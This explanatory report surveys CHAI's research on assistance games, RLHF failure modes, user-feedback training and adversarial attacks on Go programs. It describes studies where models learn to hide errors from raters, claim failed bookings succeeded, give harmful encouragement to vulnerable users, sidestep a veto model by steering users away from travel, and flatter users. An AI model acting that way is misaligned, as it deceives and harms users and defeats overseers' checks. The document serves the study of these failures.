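Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 episodes with houses it had not seen in training. The assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated human's building actions fell from 200 to 158. Together they finished 80% of the house on average, compared with 71% for the simulated human alone. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the search helped by giving the network better decisions to learn from, not by adding computation during play.

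### A human model from eighteen recordings

The assistant trained with a simulated human, so it could help real people only if the simulation resembled them. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 episodes in which five people built houses. An experienced Minecraft player helped in half of the episodes, without seeing the blueprint. They then compared three ways to model a human: training a program to build houses for maximum reward, training a network to imitate the recordings, and combining imitation with planning.

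| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | Built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The error is −log *p*, as in pretraining, averaged over the actions that people took when building alone. The programs trained only for reward predicted people badly and built far faster than people do. The imitator predicted individual actions best but built too slowly. Its small mistakes added up, and each one could lead to a situation unlike any in the recordings, where it had little to copy.

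The combined model uses a published method called piKL to search for actions that earn reward, guided by the imitator's probabilities. A single setting controls the balance between reward and imitation. In five minutes, the model finished 60% of the house with more weight on reward and 36% with more weight on imitation, compared with 42% for real players. The researchers chose a value in between, with which the model finished 44%.

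They also made eight human models in all, trained an assistant with each, and paired every assistant with every model. Models that combined imitation with planning generally produced the best assistants, and the reward-only models the worst. This is useful evidence against an assumption in much of the older theory, including CHAI's own, that humans are rational apart from some random noise.

The simulated human also differs from the one in the 2016 theory in that it plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it never acts in order to teach. Any teaching can only come from habits the imitator picked up from the recordings. AssistanceZero finds a good response to a fixed human, which is closer to Alan Fern's 2014 problem than to the two-player game Berkeley built on it.

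### Tests against other assistants and with real players

Laidlaw and colleagues next compared their assistant with two others, made by imitating the early stages of language-model training. For the "pretrained" assistant, a human model built 10,000 houses, and a network learned to predict its actions without seeing the blueprints. The resulting assistant works like GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It builds only when it is confident of the human's next action. They made the second assistant by fine-tuning this network on recordings of the expert helper, after trying 540 combinations of settings. All three assistants worked with the best human model.

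| Assistant | House finished | Human building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The gap is large, but the assistants were trained very differently. The fine-tuned assistant copied an expert from nine recorded episodes and never practised. AssistanceZero practised with a simulated human for about eight million steps, and its training program had access to the answers. The comparison shows that practice can achieve much more than copying a few examples. It does not separate the benefit of practice from the benefit of treating the task as an assistance game, although PPO's failure shows that practice alone was not enough.

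Sixteen people then played with the assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues gave each person a different house to build. After one practice build, participants built the same house four more times in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert who could not see the blueprint. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the fine-tuned assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

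Participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. In one recording, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. The player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant starts breaking the others. It had learned, without a programmed rule, that a broken block is evidence about the blueprint, as expected from the theory.

### The missing comparison with RLHF

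Laidlaw and colleagues offer assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not train an assistant with RLHF. They explain that the Minecraft equivalent of comparing two replies would be comparing two single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. They add that language models often perform nearly as well with fine-tuning alone as with RLHF.

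The first reason is only partly convincing. In 2017, researchers used RLHF to train simulated robots and game-playing programs by having people compare short clips of behaviour, and raters could have compared clips of building too. The second reason applies to language models that learned a lot in pretraining, and a Minecraft network fine-tuned on nine episodes is a poor substitute for one. The claim that assistance games outperform RLHF therefore remains untested, even in Minecraft.

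The experiment also used no language model and tested only one kind of task, which the researchers chose partly because a university laboratory could afford it. Their simulator runs about 100 times faster than Minecraft. The game doesn't test the theory's claims about safety either. It has no off switch, and the training houses came from the same collection as the test houses, so the assistant never faced the case that most worried CHAI's critics, in which a person has a goal that the assistant's training has ruled out.

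Among the groups' responses to language models, AssistanceZero counts as holding course. Five years after GPT-3, it made the old method work on a much bigger problem, using a network that had not been trained on any text.

### From blocks to messages

The paper ends with a proposal for applying the method to language models. Messages replace building actions, and the conversation so far is the state. The hidden goal is a task description drawn from a large collection. A second language model plays the human, who knows the task. This model could be given only a prompt or also be trained further on real conversations. When the conversation ends, a third model uses the task description to judge whether the assistant completed the task. For programming, tests could replace the judge.

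Laidlaw and colleagues expected that rewarding an assistant at the end of a conversation would give it a reason to ask questions at the beginning. They also expected it to have less reason to deceive, because fooling the simulated human would not fool a judge who knows the task. If the human could not see some of the programming tests, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that the human had missed.

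Shirley Wu and colleagues used parts of this approach in *CollabLLM* (2025), which came out before the AssistanceZero paper. They scored each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and how well it would turn out. In a study with 201 people, their training method raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%.

The closest match to the full recipe also comes from Berkeley. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used computers provided by CHAI and cited AssistanceZero, though they presented their work as a study of simulated users. They took real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models and had a language model summarise what each user wanted. They gave this summary to the simulated user and the judges but not to the assistant. They then trained the assistant,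 a model with 3 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on conversations of up to five turns.

The researchers varied only the simulated user that the assistant trained with. One was an ordinary language model instructed to play a person. Another was further trained on what people wrote in about 270,000 real conversations. Afterwards, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing model did no better than the original, winning 50.6% of comparisons, while the one trained with the model of real users won 58.1%.

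In a further test that helps explain the difference, both assistants scored about 89 out of 100 with the role-playing user. With the more realistic user, the assistant trained on role-play dropped to 73, while the other scored 82.5. Role-playing models are cooperative and write well-organised messages, so an assistant that trains with them is unprepared for people who are vague or leave things out. A larger model of real users helped, but a larger role-playing model did not.

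These results support the Minecraft finding that a human model should learn from human data. However, the extra training that Laidlaw and colleagues had called a possible addition turned out to be essential. The Minecraft algorithm may not be needed, since Suh and colleagues used no goal head or tree search, only a close relative of PPO. This probably worked in part because a language model can already make reasonable guesses about what people want, which the Minecraft network had to learn from nothing. The gains were largest in creative writing, role-play and editing, with no clear improvement in mathematics or programming. The experiment measured people's preferences and the quality of replies, so it is still unclear whether such training makes assistants ask more questions or deceive less.

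Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT kept the goals explicit but did no training. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), Ma, Qu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. They thought the obstacle was that these games assume a fixed goal from a known set. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", then settle on a vanilla cake for twelve people, and later mention that it must contain no dairy. The paper's version of the game replaces θ with a set of goals in plain language that can grow, shrink and change. A language model proposes sets of goals during the conversation, compares them in pairs, and drops the less likely ones. A separate prompt is used to choose the next action.

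In shopping, household-robot and programming tasks, at least one version of this method matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals, at a somewhat higher cost. Language-model judges gave most of the scores. In a smaller but more revealing multiple-choice test, the pairwise method found the right goal every time when it was among 20 candidates, compared with about 60% for simpler prompts. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, the method was right 33% of the time, no better than a model that answered directly. Generating the right goal was much harder than ranking the candidates. Yudkowsky and Russell had disagreed over much the same difficulty, since a machine cannot learn a goal that its initial beliefs leave out.

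A more recent method does without one of the recipe's main safeguards, the informed judge. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulated users to rate each reply privately from 1 to 5 before answering it. These ratings serve as the assistant's reward, so training needs no separate judge and takes less than half the computation. But the researchers deliberately limited the simulated user's private thoughts to things a real user could notice, so the assistant may not be penalized for mistakes the user cannot see. Laidlaw and colleagues had wanted an informed judge to avoid this problem, so the newer method may bring back a weakness of RLHF.

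### Helping without guessing the goal

Dragan and other researchers at Berkeley and Princeton also applied empowerment, the earlier alternative to inferring rewards, to language models that suggest code. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) observed in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that these assistants often start well but then write the wrong function, which the programmer has to fix. Asking questions would prevent this but interrupt the programmer. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

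Training needs only a collection of finished programs. For each program, the method picks a random point and uses a language model to calculate how probable the following text is. It keeps the longest stretch of that text whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and the assistant learns to write that much and then stop. If the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.24, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

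The link to empowerment is an inequality. A programmer's empowerment at some point in the text is the mutual information *I* between the next token she writes and the text that comes later, or roughly how much her choice affects the rest of the program. It can be no larger than the entropy *H* of that next token, which measures how unpredictable it is:

*I*(next token; later text) ≤ *H*(next token)

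If the next token is easy to predict, writing it gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant may as well write it for her. But a token that is hard to predict, such as a variable's name, can also make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant will sometimes stop where she has nothing important to decide.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 programming contest problems, with a language model acting as the programmer. With one small assistant model, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person spent 15 minutes with Empower and 15 minutes with the same model without the special training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. For this study they lowered the threshold to about 6%, which a ten-token suggestion meets if each token has a probability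 of about 76%.

Most participants (78%) said they would rather use Empower than the other assistant (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. 61% found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. These averages imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Participants seem to have liked Empower largely because it interrupted them less. These measures don't show that they solved more problems with it.

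Like the pretrained assistant in Minecraft, which built almost nothing, an assistant trained with Empower acts only when it can predict the human's next step. This kind of help may suit coding better than Minecraft because so much code is routine. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of the assistance game in which the human's influence over the future serves as a proxy for the unknown reward. This simplifies training, which requires no simulated user, judge or list of goals, but it also limits what the assistant can do. AssistanceZero could work out the shape of a roof and finish it while the player built something else, whereas an assistant trained with Empower stops when it would have to guess what the person wants.

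## Applying theories of reward to language-model training

Researchers at Berkeley already had a theory that covered RLHF. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2019), Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan treated everything a person does to guide a machine as a choice from a set of options. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses among all the ways of doing it, someone who presses an off switch chooses stopping over continuing, and someone who compares two replies in RLHF chooses one over the other. A machine can infer the reward from the choice if it has the set of options and a rough estimate of how reliably people pick what they want.

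In this view, RLHF makes the strong assumptions that the people giving feedback see everything that matters, approve only of what is good for them, have preferences that stay the same, and all want the same things. CHAI's researchers knew from work on robots and social media how each assumption could fail, and they applied that knowledge to language models.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

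Someone who asks an assistant to install software usually sees only a log of the work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches an assistant when its raters see only part of what it does. In their model, the rater estimates the value of a run by averaging over the possible events that could have produced its log. She is more likely to prefer the run with the higher estimate. The training program, like standard RLHF, treats her choices as if she had seen everything.

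Let *G* be the real value of a run and *G*ₒ the value the rater would estimate from what she sees. With enough comparisons, RLHF selects the policy with the highest average *G*ₒ, not the highest average *G*. The rater can be wrong in either direction:

- overestimation error: *E*⁺ = max(0, *G*ₒ − *G*)
- underestimation error: *E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *G*ₒ)

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF selects with the best policy and define two failures. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average *E*⁺ than the best policy and looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average *E*⁻ than the best policy but is actually worse, because it gives up value to impress the rater.

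Their main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same log. If RLHF selects a policy whose real value is lower than the best policy's, that policy must show at least one of the two failures. A policy's apparent value is its real value plus its average *E*⁺ minus its average *E*⁻. If the selected policy has a lower real value than the best policy but a higher apparent value, its average *E*⁺ must be higher or its average *E*⁻ must be lower.

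In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics chips. The drivers are worth 1 to the user and CUDA 10. A failed attempt lowers the total by 5, or by 6 if the assistant hides the error message, because users dislike hidden errors. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the rater sees only the drivers in the log, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. She therefore estimates the total as −2, the average of the two.

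| Policy | Real value if CUDA fails | Apparent value if CUDA fails | Real average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and show errors | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | −5 | −2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | – | – | 1 | −2 |

RLHF teaches this assistant to hide its errors, which is deceptive inflation, even though the rater already thinks there is a one-half chance that a log showing no errors conceals a failure. With the rewards in this example, she would have to put that chance above five-sixths before hiding errors stopped increasing the assistant's reward.

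More suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is now to stop after the drivers, which has a value of 1 but looks like −4.4 to her. Trying CUDA openly has a value of −2.5, which she judges correctly. RLHF therefore selects an assistant that attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show the rater that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

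An obvious remedy is to give the training program information about what the rater saw and believed. Even then, her choices may not be enough to infer what she wants. A successful installation of CUDA produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so her comparisons can't show whether she values the two cases differently. A reward function that gives extra reward for succeeding with error-hiding turned on therefore fits her feedback as well as the true one does.

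Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method with a simulated rater in four versions of such examples. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the corrected method found it in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. The method requires knowing the rater's exact beliefs, which nobody does for a real person. Small errors about those beliefs do little harm, however, if the feedback would be enough to identify the best policy were the beliefs known exactly.

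The paper shows that there is an incentive for the behaviour, but not how often real training produces it. It also assumes that the log depends only on what happened, so the assistant cannot write a misleading report. Today's coding agents usually describe their own work to the user, which gives them another way to look better than they are.

### Training on what users like

Companies can also collect unpaid feedback from their own users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model learns from this feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Micah Carroll was a doctoral student at CHAI, and Dragan was a co-author.

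They started with a small Llama model that its maker, Meta, had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The conversations began from 128,000 different openings and were of four kinds:

- A user in a therapy-like chat wants encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.
- A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant sees.
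- A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that gives away the user's own opinion.

After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained the model on those that users had rated especially well or badly. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single ratings rather than the comparisons that ordinary RLHF needs.

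Within a few rounds the model had learned to encourage drug use, say that failed bookings had succeeded, and agree with extreme political views. In these runs every user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, particularly in therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whose background notes suggested they were easily led, still gave good ratings to harmful encouragement.

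Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with the rest. Harmful replies to everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%, but it could tell the groups apart, so it could harm the vulnerable users without losing that approval. It did this even when it wasn't told that these users were gullible.

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the model still encouraged harm in the therapy chats. But it scored better on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, so the change mainly made the problem harder to notice. A model trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored the same on these tests as before training.

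The researchers also had a second language model veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and they tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The veto model was worse at spotting this than at spotting the lies.

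Letting the model reason in private before replying almost never stopped the harm either. Its reasoning usually justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but they warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches a reply.

The experiment had no real users, and the researchers call one of the four settings unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in a different family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. The best outside support came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI explained in May that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. This confirms that user ratings can make a widely used product worse. It doesn't show that ChatGPT singled out vulnerable people, which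 is the more worrying behaviour claimed in the paper and the one that ordinary testing would be most likely to miss.

### Preferences that a system can change

Before working on language models, Carroll studied recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos people see. What people see affects what they later want, so a recommender optimized for clicks over a long period can get more of them by making its users more predictable or easier to please.

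In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan tried to predict, before a recommender's release, how it would change its users' preferences. They used past data to train a model of how people's choices change in response to what they see. They then trained recommenders to keep those changes within a range they considered safe. These recommenders still held users' attention, though the users were again simulated.

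In 2023, Smitha Milli, Carroll and others followed this with a study of real Twitter users. Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's ranking showed people more angry and partisan posts, and people did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. This is good evidence that engagement is a poor measure of what people want, though it doesn't show that the ranking changed their preferences.

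Keeping changes within a safe range requires deciding which changes are safe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which Carroll wrote with Foote, Anand Siththaranjan, Russell and Dragan, addresses this problem. In its model, unlike in an ordinary assistance game, the reward parameter θ can change at every step, and the machine's actions affect how it changes. This makes it unclear what doing what a person wants means, because the person may want different things at the start and at the end.

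In an invented example of this difficulty, a news assistant serves one reader for three months. At first, the reader values a month of balanced news at 5 and a month of conspiracy stories at 1. After one month of conspiracy stories, the reader values another month of them at 9.

| Whose preferences count | Three months of balanced news | Three months of conspiracy stories |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's at the start | 15 | 3 |
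| The reader's in each month | 15 | 19 |
| The reader's at the end | 15 | 27 |

A system that aims for approval in each month will change the reader's preferences. Judging everything by the reader's first preferences prevents this, but it would also stop an assistant from helping someone learn to enjoy opera or lose the desire to gamble. Carroll and colleagues examined eight possible standards. Each either created an incentive to influence people in ways they might not want or was so cautious that the system could do little for them. Later that year, Williams and colleagues reviewed proposed solutions and doubted that any would prevent harm without unrealistic assumptions.

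The argument is conceptual and includes no experiments with trained language models. Its relevance to chatbots depends on the length of time over which they are trained to maximize reward. A model trained only on ratings of single replies gets no extra reward for changing a person's tastes over several months. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. They expect better methods for long conversations to make manipulation more effective. If so, CHAI's older work on recommenders will become more relevant to assistants that remember their users.

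### Raters who want different things

RLHF usually trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons. When people disagree, training combines their preferences by some rule, even if the designers never chose one. Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that standard preference learning ranks options by the *Borda count*, a voting method that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

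Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and the other 40% prefer B. With only these two replies, A wins. Now add reply C, a slightly clumsier version of B. The 60% rank the replies A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Share of raters who prefer it to each alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

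If raters compare every pair equally often, adding a worse copy of B makes the reward model score B highest, although most people still prefer A to either alternative. Voting theorists call a rule *independent of clones* if such copies cannot change the result, and the Borda count lacks this property. This matters more for language models than for elections, because a model easily produces many near-copies of the same reply.

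A group of voting theorists and AI researchers discussed such problems in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). The group included Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon, Rachel Freedman and Wesley Holliday of Berkeley, and Russell. The paper argues that developers should decide openly who gives feedback, what form it takes and which rule combines it, with help from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Its suggestions include combining raters' rankings into a group ranking before training the reward model, and predicting how each of many people would judge a reply and then simulating a vote.

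CHAI's interest in this, too, predated chatbots. Russell had listed "social aggregation theory" among the centre's subjects in 2022. In 2020, he and four colleagues had extended assistance games to a machine that serves several people, who may exaggerate their preferences to get more of its help. In this game, people first do some of the work themselves. If their own work brings them a large enough share of the reward, they lose more by exaggerating than they gain, so their behaviour reveals what they want. People who rate chatbot replies do no such work and lose nothing by exaggerating.

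The 2024 paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiment. Theorists have known since the 1950s that no voting rule has every property one might want, so a developer who follows the paper's advice must still decide which properties to give up. But the case for choosing a rule deliberately is strong, because a developer who doesn't choose will probably get the Borda count by default. The same year, Tianyi Qiu, an intern at CHAI, addressed a related practical problem in *Representative Social Choice*, which studies how well a sample of people and questions can represent a whole population.

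### How far a model should drift from its starting point

RLHF penalizes a model for drifting from the fine-tuned model it started as, and *Correlated Proxies* (2025), by Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Dragan, asks how to measure that drift. A reward model is useful because its scores correlate with what people want, at least for the replies that the fine-tuned model tends to give. Training moves the model toward other replies, where the correlation may not hold.

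Let *r* be that correlation. Measure the learned reward and the true reward in standard deviations over the original model's behaviour, and let χ² ("chi-squared") measure how far the trained model's behaviour has moved. Then

true gain ≥ (gain in learned reward − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)) / *r*

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and training raises the learned reward by 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.25, so the apparent improvement may be a loss.

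Companies usually measure drift with KL divergence instead, which depends on the logarithm of each change in probability. If a reply's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, KL divergence rises by only about 0.1, while χ² rises by about 100. A strong penalty is most useful for replies that were once rare, because the reward model has the least information about them. The researchers found that penalising χ² generally prevented more damage than penalising KL divergence, both in RLHF and in simulations of problems such as traffic control. The guarantee remains theoretical for real assistants, because nobody can measure how well a reward model correlates with what people want.

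### Studies of language models themselves

Reward models often give higher scores to replies that agree with the user than to accurate ones. Henry Papadatos, a visiting student at CHAI, and Freedman tried to correct this in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect when a reward model was processing a flattering reply, and subtracted the probe's output from the reward. Several open models flattered users less when the researchers optimised them for the corrected score. CHAI described the method as a general way to reduce behaviour that RLHF does not discourage enough. That may be optimistic, since the booking assistant that learned to get around a veto suggests that a model optimised strongly enough could learn kinds of flattery that a probe misses.

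CHAI also published *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, arguing that such a definition was urgently needed. The political chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained shows why user approval alone cannot define neutrality. A chatbot that agrees with each user would please both the left and the right, but few people would call it neutral.

Other researchers at the centre studied when a machine should ask for help. Ben Plaut, a postdoctoral fellow, thinks that many safety failures happen because a model handles unfamiliar situations badly, according to CHAI's *Our People*. He, Khanh Nguyen and Tu Trinh found that chat models poorly estimate how likely their multiple-choice answers are to be right. However, the more capable models still assigned lower probabilities to their wrong answers than to their right ones. A model could therefore improve its results by declining to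 answer when the probability it assigned to its answer was low.

Most of this group's work on asking for help used no language model. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Plaut, Nguyen and Mohamad Danesh studied CoinRun, a simple video game. During training the coin is always at the far right, so the agent learns to run right and ignores the coin when it is somewhere else. Letting the agent ask an expert for help improved its results. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake, apparently because its network had never learned to represent the coin and so the agent could not be unsure about it.

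The same four researchers built a set of test problems for this decision in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025). In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, presented the same year, Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Russell proved that, in general, a learner must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a disaster eventually. If the expert's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the learner can ask less and less often and still be nearly as safe as the expert.

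### How far CHAI's publications moved

CHAI's bibliography, *Research*, sorts the centre's publications by subject. The section on value alignment is the closest to the centre's original purpose. The table shows the number of distinct titles in that section that mention language models or RLHF.

| Year | Papers on value alignment | Titles that name language models or RLHF | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
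| 2019 | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 27 | 1 | 4% |
| 2023 | 21 | 4 | 19% |

Counting papers by title misses some that are about language models, such as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). The one paper counted for 2022, by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, was about estimating uncertainty in reward models for language. Many of the other papers in all three years were about robots, imitation or the mathematics of reward functions.

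The change looks larger across the whole bibliography, where no title from 2019 mentions language models or RLHF and sixteen from 2023 do. But nine of those sixteen papers came from the groups of two affiliated professors, Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley and Tom Griffiths at Princeton. The nine are mostly about planning, following instructions, or comparing models with human minds. Both professors run large laboratories of their own, so these papers are weak evidence of a decision by CHAI.

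The centre's description of itself changed less than what its researchers read. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, called the release of ChatGPT a turning point. The report still listed the year's work under assistance games, recommender systems, adversarial robustness, cooperation among several agents, and social impacts, with no separate heading for language models.

The bibliography ends in 2023, so the same count cannot be made for 2025 and 2026. This report instead uses seven papers from those years with CHAI authors or support, chosen for their bearing on reward and assistance. Two of them, the paper on the coding assistant Empower and the Berkeley study of simulated users, are mainly about language models. *Correlated Proxies* uses RLHF as one test among several. The other four are not about language models. They are AssistanceZero, the 2026 paper on learning algorithms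 for assistance games, and the two 2025 papers on asking for help. Seven hand-picked papers cannot give a reliable percentage, and choosing them for their bearing on assistance probably favours the older programme.

The evidence suggests that CHAI partly shifted its work to language models. Its alignment papers did not cover them at first, but a substantial minority did by 2023, while work on the older subjects continued. The call for posters for CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) included "LLM safety and guardrails" as one of fifteen suggested topics, the first of which was provably beneficial AI.

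## The argument for provable safety

Provably beneficial AI had been CHAI's aim from its early years, and the arrival of language models made Russell argue for it more insistently. In *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), the annual report that called ChatGPT a turning point, he wrote that an AI system must do more than seem to work: "it must be possible to prove that it will work", in unexpected situations as well as expected ones. His argument has four steps:

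1. Engineers do not design a trained network in the traditional sense, so it works "according to unknown principles".
2. Tests cover only the situations that somebody tries, and a system in use will meet others.
3. If a failure could be catastrophic, the developer should have to show in advance that it is extremely unlikely, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do.
4. Engineers should therefore build dangerous systems from parts they understand, so that they can prove how the whole will behave.

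Testing can establish little about rare disasters. If a system passes all of *n* independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. In January 2026 Russell suggested that an acceptable risk of human extinction from AI might be one in 100 million per year, according to Stellar Moments' webinar summary, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). To show by testing alone that a system meets this standard, a developer would need about 300 million years of operation without a disaster. Running many copies at once would save time, but only if the tests resembled real use and the system did not behave better when it recognised a test.

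The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that engineers can build useful AI from parts they understand. CHAI had asked experts about this before ChatGPT came out, at its first government-funded workshop, held in Berkeley on 7–9 October 2022. The workshop was on "provably safe and beneficial" AI, and its 51 participants included specialists in programming languages, control theory, safety engineering and law. The US National Science Foundation, which funded it, wanted a research plan to help it decide whether to start a grant programme of up to $40 million over three years. The workshop programme in CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop* included the question of whether transparent systems with well-defined parts could ever achieve general intelligence, and what was missing, so the organisers evidently considered this unresolved.

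Russell calls such systems *well-founded AI*. In his slides *Safe AI* (Russell, 2023), he proposed building them with probabilistic programming languages. A probabilistic program includes probabilities, such as how often a disease causes a fever. People can read each assumption and work out its consequences, which they cannot do with the billions of numbers in a neural network. CHAI published little of this kind. The 2023 progress report lists twelve different publications under Russell's name, and only one title mentions probabilistic programs.

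### How a weak player beat the best Go programs

CHAI's most vivid evidence against trained networks came from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its output in any position but could not see its weights.

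Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won every game against KataGo without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any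 human, and 72% when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary loses to amateurs, but its method is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without a computer's help.

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary almost stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the new KataGo at 4,096 steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also tested a more thorough defence, with nine rounds of training an adversary to find weaknesses and training KataGo to resist it. They then trained new adversaries against the resulting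 systems.

| Defence | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

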